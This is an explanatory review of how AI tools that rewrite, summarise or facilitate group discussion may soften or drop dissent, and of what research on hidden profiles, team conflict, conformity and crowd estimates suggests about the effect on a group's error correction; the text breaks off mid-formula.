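# Does AI mediation that softens disagreement weaken a group's error correction?

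## What it means for an AI to soften disagreement

Groups that make decisions together, such as hiring panels, boards and project teams, catch some of their mistakes because a member disagrees. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now rewrite members' messages, summarise meetings, draft joint statements and steer live discussions, and they often make disagreement milder in the process. Whether this weakens a group's ability to catch mistakes is an open question, partly because "softening" covers several different things.

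Suppose a hospital panel of four is hiring a chief pharmacist, and three members like a candidate called Hall. Only the fourth, Ruth, knows that the licensing board suspended Hall's licence in April and has not restored it. She writes in the panel's group chat, "Did anyone actually check this man? The board suspended his licence in April. We cannot hire him."

A writing assistant in the chat software might turn this into "One thing to flag before we go on: the board suspended Hall's licence in April, so we cannot hire him." Removing the accusation is an example of *softening of tone*, which makes a message less hostile or blunt without changing its claim.

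Or the assistant might send "It could be worth another look at Hall's licensing history before we finalise." This turns a bar to hiring into a small task that a busy colleague could reasonably leave until after the offer. This is *softening of position*, in which the objection sounds weaker than Ruth thinks it is.

The assistant might instead leave Ruth's message alone but omit her objection from that evening's recap, which reads "The panel agreed that Hall is the strongest candidate. Next step: offer letter." This is *loss of visibility*, where an objection drops out of what the group reads. The hospital director who signs the contract has no way of knowing that anyone objected.

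*Error correction* is a group's move from a wrong belief or choice to a right one. The panel started with a wrong choice, Hall. It would correct that error through discussion if it dropped him because of Ruth's message, or through later evidence if it dropped him a week later, when a routine check found the suspension.

### Telling the three kinds apart

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell a change of position from a change of tone. They split an opinionated message into a proposition, the statement under discussion, and a stance, the sender's attitude to it on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Suppose Ruth disagrees strongly with the proposition "we should hire Hall", and an AI assistant rewrites her message. If her colleagues read the new version and place her at "disagree" (which the paper calls "moderation") or at "neutral"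 ("moderation to neutral"), the assistant has softened her position, however polite or rude the wording. If they still place her at "disagree strongly", it has changed at most her tone. An assistant can also cause the opposite change, "polarization", in which a mild objection reads as a strong one.

In practice, changing a message's tone can also change the position it conveys. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, point out that people ask polishing tools to remove shouting, profanity, repeated punctuation, and intensifiers, which style guides call excessive. In human writing, these are also the usual signs of how hostile or upset the sender is. Ruth's "did anyone actually check" is rude, but it also shows her colleagues that she is willing to annoy three people over this. Removing the rudeness would preserve the fact but may also remove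 a hint of how much she minds.

How much this softening matters depends on whether readers can adjust for it. Chen and Chen distinguish a "shift", which readers can learn to undo, from a "collapse", which they can't. If an assistant softened every message by the same amount, that would be a shift, and the panel would soon learn to read "worth another look" as "stop". A collapse happens when the assistant turns a quibble and an alarm into nearly the same sentence, because practice won't help the panel tell them apart.

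A summary can hide disagreement without rewording it. Safahi (2026), in *The Summary Drops the Dissent*, argues that a summary keeps roughly what people repeated and cuts what one person said once. This favours consensus, which people repeat, over an objection, which is often a single remark that nobody picked up. The article is an opinion piece based on long experience of meetings and has no data, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. Safahi also notes that when a decision goes wrong, the useful first question is whether anybody saw it coming. If the recap left out the objection, a group that reads only the recap will wrongly conclude that nobody did.

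### Where AI enters a group

In *AI-mediated communication*, a system modifies, augments or generates messages on a person's behalf. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, sort the systems that join group discussions into moderation, facilitation, mediation and debating. For error correction, it helps to group systems instead by what the AI handles.

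The smallest unit an AI can soften is one member's message. The member presses a "polish" button, or the software suggests a rewording as she types. If she sees the result before it goes out, she can reject it, a check that is missing at most other points where an AI can soften disagreement. Her colleagues may not know that an AI was involved. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also maps a less visible arrangement, in which a member consults a chatbot alone and passes on all or selected parts of its output.

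At the next point, the AI takes in what everybody said and returns a single text. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes tools that do this by recording, transcribing and summarising meetings. Other systems write a joint statement for members to endorse, and the best known of these is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. In a single text, Ruth's objection has to share limited space with everyone else's views. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) usefully distinguishes AI that discovers consensus from AI that generates it. For example, a tool might find that all four panel members had privately rated the runner-up as acceptable, which is a consensus that already existed. If it instead composes a sentence about Hall that all four can accept, the agreement is new,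 and the tool may have produced it by leaving out the licence.

An *AI mediator* rewrites, relays, summarises or combines what members say to each other. An *AI facilitator* steers the discussion by sharing out turns, prompting quiet members, asking questions and summing up the discussion so far. Lee and colleagues observe that such tools mostly treat disagreement as a problem of coordination and not as a social risk. A prompt to speak helps Ruth if she could not get a turn, but it helps her less if she is the most junior person in the room and fears the consequences. Moderation, which enforces the rules of a discussion, can fail more crudely. If a civility filter holds back Ruth's message because it is rude, it also holds back the information about the suspension.

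Finally, an AI can supply objections of its own. Lee and colleagues built a system that posts counterarguments to the position the majority seems to be settling on. A second version also paraphrases private messages from a junior member and posts them as its own. The other members cannot tell which of its objections came from a colleague.

That design mixes two kinds of dissent that researchers who study groups keep separate. *Authentic dissent* is disagreement voiced by someone who believes it. *Assigned dissent* is disagreement voiced by someone told to argue it, whatever they believe, as when a chair appoints a devil's advocate to attack the favoured option. If the panel's chair had told one of Hall's supporters to argue against him, that colleague might have said that Hall has never managed a large team, but would not have mentioned the suspension, because they did not know about it.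 An AI that writes counterarguments from the chat log likewise does not know what members have left out of the log. Assigned dissent can make a group look harder at its choice, and somebody may then think to check the register, but it cannot directly supply a fact that only the silent member has.

The everyday versions of these tools are already common. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of American workers had used AI on the job, based on a March 2026 survey. About 32% of workers had used it to write communications, documentation or instructions, and 31% to interpret, translate or summarise information. The evidence on notetakers is thinner. In a July 2026 poll of 500 employed Americans, which the firm Kolmogorov Law commissioned and KEYT published, 33.4% said an AI notetaker had been present in their work meetings,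 and another 22.4% could not say whether one had recorded them. None of these figures measures how often the tools handle objections, since they don't distinguish a worker who has AI draft a delivery notice from one who has it tone down a complaint.

### Agreement, convergence and accuracy

A mediator can easily appear to work because the group ends up closer together. Suppose the panel members each rate Hall from 0 to 10 before they talk, and give him 9, 8, 8 and, from Ruth, 2. After an hour of polite discussion, they rate him 8, 8, 8 and 7. The spread has shrunk from seven points to one. This narrowing of the spread of members' opinions is called *convergence*. But a pharmacist without a licence cannot do the job, so the right rating is 0, and the panel's average has moved further from it, from 6.75 to 7.75. The spread would also have narrowed if the others had lowered their ratings to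 match Ruth's, and the panel would then have moved closer to the right rating.

A group agrees when its members publicly back the same option, which they can do without changing their minds. Lee and colleagues describe this as compliance, in which people with less power go along outwardly but keep their disagreement to themselves. Ruth might vote for Hall and still privately rate him at 2. A discussion can also look harmonious because the people who felt unheard have left it, a possibility that *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) raises about online networks. For example, the three remaining panel members would agree completely if Ruth resigned.

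Accuracy, unlike the other two, has to be checked against something outside the group. The question about Hall can be checked in the licensing register. No similar record can show whether a town should build a park or a library, although members may rely on false figures when they argue about it, and a good discussion may expose those. So a mediator could make people much more willing to live with a decision without affecting error correction.

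### Two causal chains

The claim under test is that when an AI softens an objection, the objection looks minor, so the others scrutinise it less and ask fewer questions. As a result, fewer facts come out and more errors go uncorrected. On the panel, nobody would ask Ruth how she knows about the licence. Without that discussion, another member would not mention an odd gap in Hall's employment record, which meant little on its own. Psychologists study this kind of situation with *hidden-profile* tasks, where a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that different members hold. Softening an objection need not have these effects. Somebody may look up the register out of habit, or a colleague may take a politely worded warning just as seriously as a rude one. Still, Enríquez and colleagues, who want AI in group discussion, warn of premature consensus and of summaries that under-represent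 minority views.

The rival chain begins with the same intervention but ends with the group catching more errors. A milder message gives less offence, so people go on talking and listening, and more objections get a proper hearing. This is close to Enríquez and colleagues' own view. They hold that deliberation works by transforming disagreement rather than suppressing it, and they want AI to flag offensive wording and suggest alternatives while leaving the substance of a dispute alone. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), students discussed Spritz, an AI mediator for team chat, which one called "a lubricant for team emotions". They valued it most when somebody had to reconsider or concede, and they did not expect it to make disagreement go away. A panel cannot correct itself until somebody concedes, and the member who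 proposed Hall will find that easier if nobody has just called him careless.

Both chains can run in the same group and even through the same tool. *GroupEnvoy* (2026), a paper on relations between opposed groups, credits neutral AI mediators with reducing social anxiety but faults them for presenting the other side's views in a "neutralized, aggregated form".

An example with invented numbers shows what decides between the chains. For Ruth's fact to correct the panel's error, she has to voice it, it has to reach the others more or less intact, and they have to act on it. Without AI, the chances of these steps might be 50%, 100% and 40%, because she half expects a row and may keep quiet, and her bluntness puts people off if she does speak. The panel then catches the error 20% of the time. An assistant might make her more likely to speak (80%) and the others more likely to act on what they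 hear (50%). If it softens only her tone, so that the objection always arrives intact, the panel catches the error 40% of the time. If it waters down or drops the objection in half of all cases, and a watered-down objection changes nothing, the figure falls back to 20%. If it does so more often than that, the panel would do better with her original rude message. But if Ruth would never have spoken without the assistant, even an objection that usually gets lost is better than silence.

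## How disagreement helps a group find its mistakes

The hiring panel is an easy case because a single fact, that Hall has no licence, settles the decision once Ruth's colleagues hear it and believe her. Many group decisions go wrong in harder cases, where each member knows a few things that the others don't and no single fact is decisive. Hidden-profile tasks reproduce this situation, and experiments with them since the 1980s give the clearest evidence that disagreement helps a group correct itself.

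### The hidden-profile task

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three to choose a long-haul airline pilot from four candidates, A, B, C and D. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as concentrating well for long periods or being known as a know-it-all. Students in a pretest had rated these attributes as clearly good or clearly bad and about equally important, so counting them is a fair way to compare the candidates. C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad.

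No member sees all of this. Everyone gets six attributes per candidate, some of which all three members receive and some of which are unshared information, known to one member only. The researchers divided them up like this:

| | Candidate C | A, B and D (each) |
|---|---|---|
| All three members know | 1 good, 3 bad | 4 good |
| Only one member knows | 6 good (2 per member) | 6 bad (2 per member) |
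| Each member sees | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| The group knows in total | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

In a hidden profile, each group member sees only part of the information, which makes the best option, C, look worse than it is and its rivals look better. In a pretest, 87% of the 71 students who read the complete profiles chose C, compared with 11% of the 83 who read only what a single member would see. The hidden profile is a good test of error correction because the right answer is known, nearly everyone starts out wrong, and the group has all the facts it needs to find the right answer.

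Discussion usually doesn't solve the problem, because groups often negotiate from their members' opinions instead of discussing the evidence. For example, two members like B, the third doesn't mind it, and they settle on B.

Even when members discuss the evidence, they tend to bring up facts the others already know. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which started this line of research, explains this partly by chance. A fact that three people know has three chances of coming up instead of one. If each member has a 40% chance of remembering and mentioning any given fact, an unshared fact comes up 40% of the time, but a fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). In the pilot experiment, the actual figures were 55% and 79%. Members also prefer to mention facts that favour the candidate they already like. Both tendencies work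 against C, whose six hidden strengths are each known to only one person, who probably prefers another candidate.

Discussing what everyone already knows does little to improve a group's decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that all three members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

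### Groups that start out divided

To find out whether disagreement helps, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues needed groups that differed in how much they disagreed but not in what they knew. They gave students at a German university 25 minutes to memorise their information, asked each privately which candidate they preferred, and took the sheets away. They formed the groups only after that.

In some groups, all three members preferred the same wrong candidate. In others, the members disagreed but were all wrong, for example two for A and one for B, or one each for A, B and D. In a third set, one member preferred the correct candidate, C, and the other two preferred wrong ones. A final set received the complete profiles, to check that the task worked. The researchers told every group that its members had partly different information and that one candidate was clearly the best, and they required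 a unanimous decision. They discarded 14 groups because of problems with the video recordings, which left 135.

All 19 groups with full information chose C. So did 2 of the 28 groups that began unanimous (7%), 12 of the 46 groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong (26%), and 26 of the 42 groups with one supporter of C (62%).

The 26% is the most surprising of these figures because nobody in those groups started with the right answer, so nobody could have talked the others into it. When two members wrongly backed A, a third who wrongly backed B still made it more likely that all three would end up with C. How widely the members disagreed made almost no difference. Among all groups, with or without a supporter of C, those with a single dissenter succeeded 44% of the time and those with a three-way split 43%.

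The 62% is also higher than C's initial support would predict. C would have lost every time if the majority of two had always prevailed, and would have won a third of the time if each candidate's chances had matched its number of supporters. The lone supporters of C had no more information than their colleagues and could not prove their case. The researchers attribute C's success to the group assembling the proof during the discussion, as the other members added good points about C that its supporter had never seen. A dissenter can therefore help a group without having Ruth's kind of evidence.

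The evidence for a difference between 7% and 26% is weak (p = .044). If three of the unanimous groups had found C instead of two, the same test would have given a p-value of about .11, which researchers would not normally count as statistically significant. The evidence for a difference between 26% and 62% is much stronger (p = .001), but the researchers could not assign people to groups entirely at random. They had to build the third set of groups around whoever happened to prefer C. Someone who picks C from a sheet showing three good and three bad points may be unusually good at weighing evidence, and that person's skill may explain some of the 62%. The researchers also put together unanimous groups whenever they could, because few would have formed by chance.

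Even if the results are taken at face value, disagreement alone usually wasn't enough for a group to choose correctly. About three-quarters of the groups whose members disagreed but included no supporter of C still hired the wrong pilot.

### What the disagreement changed

In the videos, unanimous groups talked for about 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the available information, while groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. Groups with disagreement also repeated each item 2.3 times on average, compared with 1.1 times in unanimous groups. Members of one unanimous group told each other whom they preferred, found that they agreed, and stopped without mentioning any attributes.

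Repetition can help because, as Klocke (2007) points out, a group can use a fact in its decision only if members have taken it in and understood it. After the discussion, the researchers asked members to write down what they remembered. Divided groups recalled an average of 9.5 facts that members had learned from each other, and unanimous groups recalled 5.2.

Discussions were also less one-sided in divided groups. The researchers scored each discussion for bias towards facts that everybody knew and facts that suited the speaker's own preference, on a scale where 0.5 is even-handed and 1 is completely one-sided. Unanimous groups averaged 0.63 and divided groups 0.55. Most of the difference arose because divided groups were more likely to return to an unfamiliar or inconvenient fact after somebody had mentioned it. They also mentioned more of the facts that not everybody knew (56% to 63%,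 depending on how the group was divided, against 42% in unanimous groups). But they mentioned more of the facts that everybody knew too, so the balance between the two hardly changed, perhaps because members can't know which of their facts are new to the others. In groups split two to one, the majority showed as little bias as the dissenter.

All this helped C, as the following figures from Schulz-Hardt and colleagues show:

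| Members' preferences at the start | Groups that chose C | Share of C's attributes mentioned | Average repeats of each one mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same, wrong | 7% | 46% | 1.0 |
| Different, all wrong | 26% | 58% | 1.7 |
| Different, one right | 62% | 77% | 2.8 |

The researchers used a *mediation analysis* to test whether talk about C explains the better decisions. They first measured how strongly initial disagreement predicted a correct choice when nobody supported C, and found a coefficient of .235 (0 would mean no association). They then added the amount of discussion about C to the model. If disagreement helps by getting people to talk about C, its coefficient should shrink towards zero, and it fell to .063. The coefficient for having a supporter of C also fell, from .361 to .095.

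A supporter of C has an obvious reason to get the group talking about C, but groups whose members disagreed about A and B also talked about C more. The researchers think this happened because these groups discussed every candidate more thoroughly. To check, they measured how intensively each group discussed the other three candidates. That measure fully accounted for the link between disagreement and talk about C, while reduced bias added little.

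But they doubt that longer discussion is enough. In several earlier hidden-profile studies, groups exchanged more information without making better decisions, so the researchers think the discussion must also become less biased.

The last step of this chain, from talking about C to choosing C, is the weakest because nobody randomly assigned groups to talk about C. A group that has begun to suspect C is the best candidate will talk about C more, so some of the causation may run in the opposite direction.

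Still, the experiment gives some idea of which kinds of softening to worry about. Disagreement seems to help by keeping members from settling the matter too early, and it can do that without rudeness. If an AI softens only the tone of "You're all wrong, it has to be B", the group still knows that it is divided. If it softens the position to "B has some strengths too", the others may assume that everybody is content with A. If a summary omits the remark, people who rely on that summary are in much the same position as the unanimous groups. These are inferences, since the researchers varied what members preferred, not how they expressed it.

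### An earlier experiment in which conflict did not help

Two decades earlier, Stasser and Titus expected the same benefit but did not find it. In their experiment, groups of four chose a student body president from three candidates. The best candidate had eight good attributes, and the other two had four each. When every member had all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose the best one.

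The experimenters then hid most of the best candidate's good points in two ways. In the "consensus" version, the information was divided so that all four members would tend to prefer the same rival. In the "conflict" version, two members' information favoured one rival and the other two's favoured another. The experimenters expected this split to make members argue and so exchange more facts. But only 12% of the 17 conflict groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of the 21 consensus groups. With so few groups, that difference could easily be chance, but the result gave no sign that conflict helped.

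The makeup of the successful groups made the idea look even weaker. Seven groups in these two versions found the best candidate, and all seven had at least two members who had preferred that candidate from the start. In the whole experiment, only one group chose a candidate whom none of its members had initially supported.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argue that the experiment never properly tested disagreement. Stasser and Titus controlled what people read, hoping this would determine whom they preferred, but people often drew their own conclusions. By a later count, at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences. Many of the "conflict" and "consensus" groups may therefore not have had the level of disagreement their labels implied. To avoid this problem, the 2006 experimenters asked people for their preferences before forming the groups.

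They also mention a second possible reason, untested at the time. The earlier experiment aimed to set two pairs against each other, whereas theirs had a lone dissenter or a three-way split. Two people who agree may influence a group differently from one person alone. The later groups were also told that a correct answer existed, which may have encouraged them to keep looking, while the earlier groups only had to decide who was best suited.

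A single dissenter may not help a group much. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (2001), Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues had groups of three choose among three candidates for a professorship. None of the unanimous groups found the best candidate. Groups with a single dissenter did so only 5% of the time, even though they talked for longer than the unanimous groups and learned more from each other. Groups in which all three members disagreed succeeded 50% of the time, but because there were only three candidates, one of those members must already have favored the best one. The 2006 experiment added a fourth candidate to avoid this problem.

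This is probably because the professorship task was harder. The best candidate had six points in favour and three against, and the rivals had three of each, so a group had to bring out most of the information before the difference became clear. Among the pilots, the best candidate had seven points in favour and three against, and the rivals had four in favour and six against. One dissenter may be enough to expose a mistake only when the mistake is large.

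### When disagreement stops helping

The people in these experiments had little reason to take a disagreement personally. They met for less than two hours, had no careers at stake, and were arguing about fictional pilots. In a real team, an argument about the work can become personal.

Researchers therefore distinguish *task conflict*, which is disagreement about the work itself, from *relationship conflict*, which is friction over personalities, values or personal style. They usually measure both by asking team members in questionnaires how often they disagree about the work and how much anger or friction there is in the group. Ruth's message to the panel could cause both. Her point about the suspended licence concerns the work, but by asking "did anyone actually check this man?" she also accuses her colleagues of carelessness.

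By the early 2000s, management textbooks taught that task conflict is mostly good for teams and relationship conflict is bad. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) tested this with a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 30 studies. Teams with more task conflict performed worse, by about as much as teams with more relationship conflict did.

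*The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013) reports a second meta-analysis, first published by de Wit, Greer and Jehn in 2012. The analysis covered 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found practically no overall link between task conflict and performance. The newest and largest meta-analysis, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026), covers 268 samples of teams and again finds a negative link, though a weak one.

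| Meta-analysis | Task conflict and performance | Relationship conflict and performance |
|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | −.23 | −.22 |
| de Wit | −.01 | −.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | −.09 | −.28 |

These are average correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of −.23 means that differences in task conflict go along with about 5% of the variation in team performance, and −.09 means less than 1%. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation for task conflict lies between −.48 and .30 in 80% of settings, so it is probably positive in some kinds of team.

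In all three analyses, those teams differed from others in how closely the two kinds of conflict went together. The average correlation between the two was .54 in De Dreu and Weingart. Task conflict had a correlation of only −.10 with performance where the overlap was below average, compared with −.35 where it was average or above. Disagreement about the work seems to do most harm in teams where it comes with personal friction.

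In teams that mainly made decisions, relationship conflict also looked clearly worse than task conflict (−.39 against −.20), although only four studies contributed to each figure. De Dreu and Weingart explain that a little conflict makes people think harder, but more heated conflict uses up the concentration that a difficult problem needs. They cite an experiment by Carnevale and Probst in which people who expected a hostile negotiation became less flexible and creative in their thinking, unlike people who expected a cooperative one.

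Other proposed conditions have less support. De Wit found that task conflict had better results in top management teams, and in studies that measured decision quality or financial results instead of overall performance. The finding on decision quality would matter a great deal here, since that measure is the closest of the three to error correction. Yuan and colleagues agree that task conflict does the most harm to general effectiveness, but they found that it didn't significantly improve any type of performance, and that its effect was not noticeably different in top management teams. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 78 articles about top management teams, concludes that dissent over strategy is harmful in those teams too.

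These figures don't justify getting rid of disagreement, or using an AI that hides it. The surveys measured how much conflict people noticed, whereas the hidden-profile experiments arranged for members to hold different opinions. A team that disagrees calmly and settles the matter may not report much conflict. The wording of the questionnaire also matters. Yuan and colleagues found better results for task conflict in studies that asked about debates and discussions than in studies that asked about disagreements and conflicts in general.

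It is also unclear whether conflict causes poor performance, because a failing team has more to argue about. The negative link was stronger in studies that measured conflict and performance at the same time, and in those that let teams rate their own performance, as one would expect if bad results made people remember more conflict than there was. Studies also often measured performance by productivity or a supervisor's rating. An extra ten minutes of argument lowers a team's measured efficiency, even if the team needs that time to notice a mistake.

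The surveys are, however, the best older evidence in favour of an AI that softens only tone. If task conflict is most harmful when it becomes personal, a tool that removes the insult and keeps the objection might preserve the benefit of disagreement with less harm. De Dreu and Weingart also cite a study of teams by Lovelace, Shapiro and Weingart, in which disagreement did less damage when members expressed it collaboratively and less contentiously. None of this research tested what happens when somebody else rewrites the message. Not every team would need such a tool, either. Simons and Peterson, whose work De Dreu and Weingart discuss, found that task and relationship conflict overlapped much less in teams whose members trusted each other. Members of such a team may be able to take a blunt objection as being about the work.

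## How pressure to agree hides mistakes

When a team reports little conflict, its members may agree, or one of them may have noticed a mistake and decided not to mention it. Researchers can't tell which from a questionnaire about conflict. Experiments since the 1950s have shown how readily people hold back a correct answer when everyone around them gives a wrong one. Later experiments found less obvious effects, such as people taking in fewer facts or shifting their own estimates after learning what the others think.

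### Going along in public

The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Each participant sat with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch. On certain trials, nearly all of the others gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant's turn. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of these trials, and that a later meta-analysis of 44 close replications found an average of 25%.

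Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each participant sat in the fifth of six seats, with confederates in the other five, and judged ten sets of lines. On four trials the confederates answered correctly, and almost no participant made a mistake. On the other six, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer, and participants repeated it 33% of the time on average, ranging from 10% to 47% depending on the trial.

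Those figures come from participants who earned nothing extra for being right. When the researchers paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the error rate fell to 25%. Earlier studies of payment had mixed results. In one from 1996, which Franzen and Mader describe, rewards for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task but increased it on a hard one. That study had only 90 participants, but the pattern is plausible because on a hard question people have more reason to think others know something they don't. If it holds, high stakes would protect a group mainly against obvious mistakes.

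The Bern participants also answered five political questions aloud. 72% agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. These questions have no correct answer, so the gap measures conformity rather than error.

For error correction, it matters whether people who conform also change their minds. Some may only have complied, as Ruth would if she voted for Hall against her own judgement, and a secret ballot would recover their original answers. Others may have come to doubt their own eyes, and a secret ballot wouldn't help with them. Researchers separate the two by having some participants answer aloud and others in private, after both groups have heard the same confederates. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private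 social conformity* points out that this method compares different people, so some of the difference between public and private answers may come from who was in each group.

Asch also found that a majority loses most of its influence once a single person disagrees. In results he reported in 1955, participants made only about a quarter as many errors when one confederate gave the right answers. A confederate who contradicted the majority with a different wrong answer also reduced errors. Similarly, in the airline-pilot experiment, groups whose members backed different wrong candidates did better than unanimous ones.

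An ally can only help people who notice the disagreement. Suppose one of Ruth's colleagues on the hiring panel has private doubts about Hall. A politer version of her message would still show him that he has an ally, but a watered-down version might not, and a recap that leaves her out would make the majority look unanimous. These experiments didn't test reworded dissent, but Asch's result gives a reason to expect that watering down an objection or leaving it out would silence others as well as the original objector.

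It is less clear how strong the pressure is in a real team. Asch's participants and those in Bern sat among strangers and could not discuss their answers. Franzen and Mader leave open whether colleagues would feel more pressure or find it easier to disagree. One hint that they may feel more pressure comes from a replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*. In that study, 59% of participants conformed at least once, and people conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

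### Knowing the others' preferences

Asch's participants could see the right answer, but members of a group doing a hidden-profile task can't see it until they have combined their facts. Pressure to agree can therefore make them worse at taking in those facts before they find the answer.

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*. In the first three, which simulated a group discussion, each participant read part of the information about several job candidates. Some then learned which candidates the other group members supposedly preferred, which the researchers had made up, and the rest did not. Finally, everyone read the other members' information.

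All participants eventually had the facts they needed to identify the best candidate, but those who had learned the others' preferences were less likely to do so. A memory test suggested that this was because they had paid less attention to the information that came afterwards (Jarrett, 2010, *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*).

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ruled out two other explanations: that participants were simply defending their own first choice, and that the preferences had overloaded them with extra material. In the third experiment, learning the others' preferences did harm even when one of the other members favoured the correct candidate. In the fourth, they found the same effect in 60 groups of three students who met face to face. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions begin with people exchanging their preferences.

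The 2010 study seems to contradict the airline-pilot study's finding that disagreement helps, but the two experiments made different comparisons. The airline-pilot study compared groups whose members disagreed to groups whose members agreed, while the 2010 study compared people who knew the others' preferences to people who didn't. Both results could be true if groups do best when their members hold different opinions but discuss the facts before revealing those opinions.

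If so, some disagreement may be worth hiding for a while. An AI facilitator that opened the panel's meeting with "three of you favour Hall and one is against" would be accurate and would make the disagreement visible, but members might then listen less carefully to what followed. A facilitator that collected everybody's facts first and revealed the votes later might do better. It could withhold Ruth's vote for half an hour, but this would only work if it still passed on her reason, the fact about the licence.

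### Losing independent estimates

Some groups have to settle on a number, such as a budget or a completion date. The average of many people's guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses, because errors that are too high and too low partly cancel out. This effect, called the "wisdom of crowds", works best when people's errors are independent, which they no longer are once people see each other's guesses.

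For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. They saw none of the others' answers on two questions, the group's average after each round on another two, and every individual answer on the remaining two. The students earned money for accuracy, so they gained nothing by matching the others.

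Seeing the others' answers greatly reduced the spread of estimates but did not significantly reduce the group's collective error. The true value also ended up further from the middle of the group's estimates. Yet the students became more confident than they had been when answering alone.

Lorenz and colleagues add that the group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average, but they suspect this was partly luck. Most students guessed too low, but a few guessed far too high. On the murder question, the true number was 198. Half of the first guesses were 170 or less, yet the average was 838. Students who saw such an inflated average raised their guesses, which happened to bring many of them closer to the truth.

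Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a larger experiment. They recruited people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered each question three times. People in the control groups saw no one else's answers. In "decentralised" groups, each person saw the average answer of four neighbours before answering again. In "centralised" groups, one person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer.

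The table gives the error of each group's average in standard deviations of people's first answers. In the centralised groups, this error depends on whether the central person's first guess was on the same side of the group's average as the truth.

| Type of group | Error at first | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central guess on the side of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
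| Centralised, central guess on the wrong side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The decentralised groups improved on average in 12 of 13 trials, although their error fell by only about a ninth. This was probably because people with worse guesses changed them more. Among people equally far from their neighbours' average, those who had started further from the truth tended to change their answers more (a partial correlation of .25). The group's average therefore moved towards the answers of people who kept their original guesses, which were more often nearly right.

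In a centralised group, that advantage mattered little compared with the influence of the person in the middle. The researchers could not have solved the problem by putting someone reliable there, because a person's accuracy on one question hardly predicted their accuracy on the next (average correlations of .04 and .03).

### Why the two experiments differ

Becker and colleagues' results are closer to Lorenz and colleagues' than the papers' titles suggest. Both found that people's answers converge when they see each other's. In Becker and colleagues' decentralised groups, the spread of answers fell by about 43%. In Lorenz and colleagues' groups, everyone received the same information about everyone else, so nobody had a central position, and error fell slightly, as Becker and colleagues would predict. The average of 12 guesses is also less stable than the average of 40, so Lorenz and colleagues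 could easily have missed an improvement of a ninth.

The studies also measured error differently. Lorenz and colleagues converted the guesses to logarithms, which reduces the weight of extremely high ones, while Becker and colleagues mostly used the ordinary average. Becker and colleagues also added percentage questions, because those guesses can't run into the thousands and are less lopsided.

How lopsided the first guesses are seems to matter a good deal. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of network structure depends on how the first estimates are distributed, so structure alone can't explain the results. In an earlier simulation, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), whether influence helped similarly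 depended on how diverse and accurate the group was to begin with.

The Zurich result also surprised researchers who knew the older work on feedback. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites a 2005 study in which people made better estimates after receiving either the others' arguments or statistics about the others' answers. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) attributes much of the confusion to the assumption that communication must be either helpful or harmful in general.

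### Why the direction of convergence matters

A simple identity, which Lorenz and colleagues also give, shows how a group can converge without becoming more accurate. If T is the truth, x is a member's estimate and m is the mean of all the estimates, then:

(m − T)² = average of (x − T)² − average of (x − m)²

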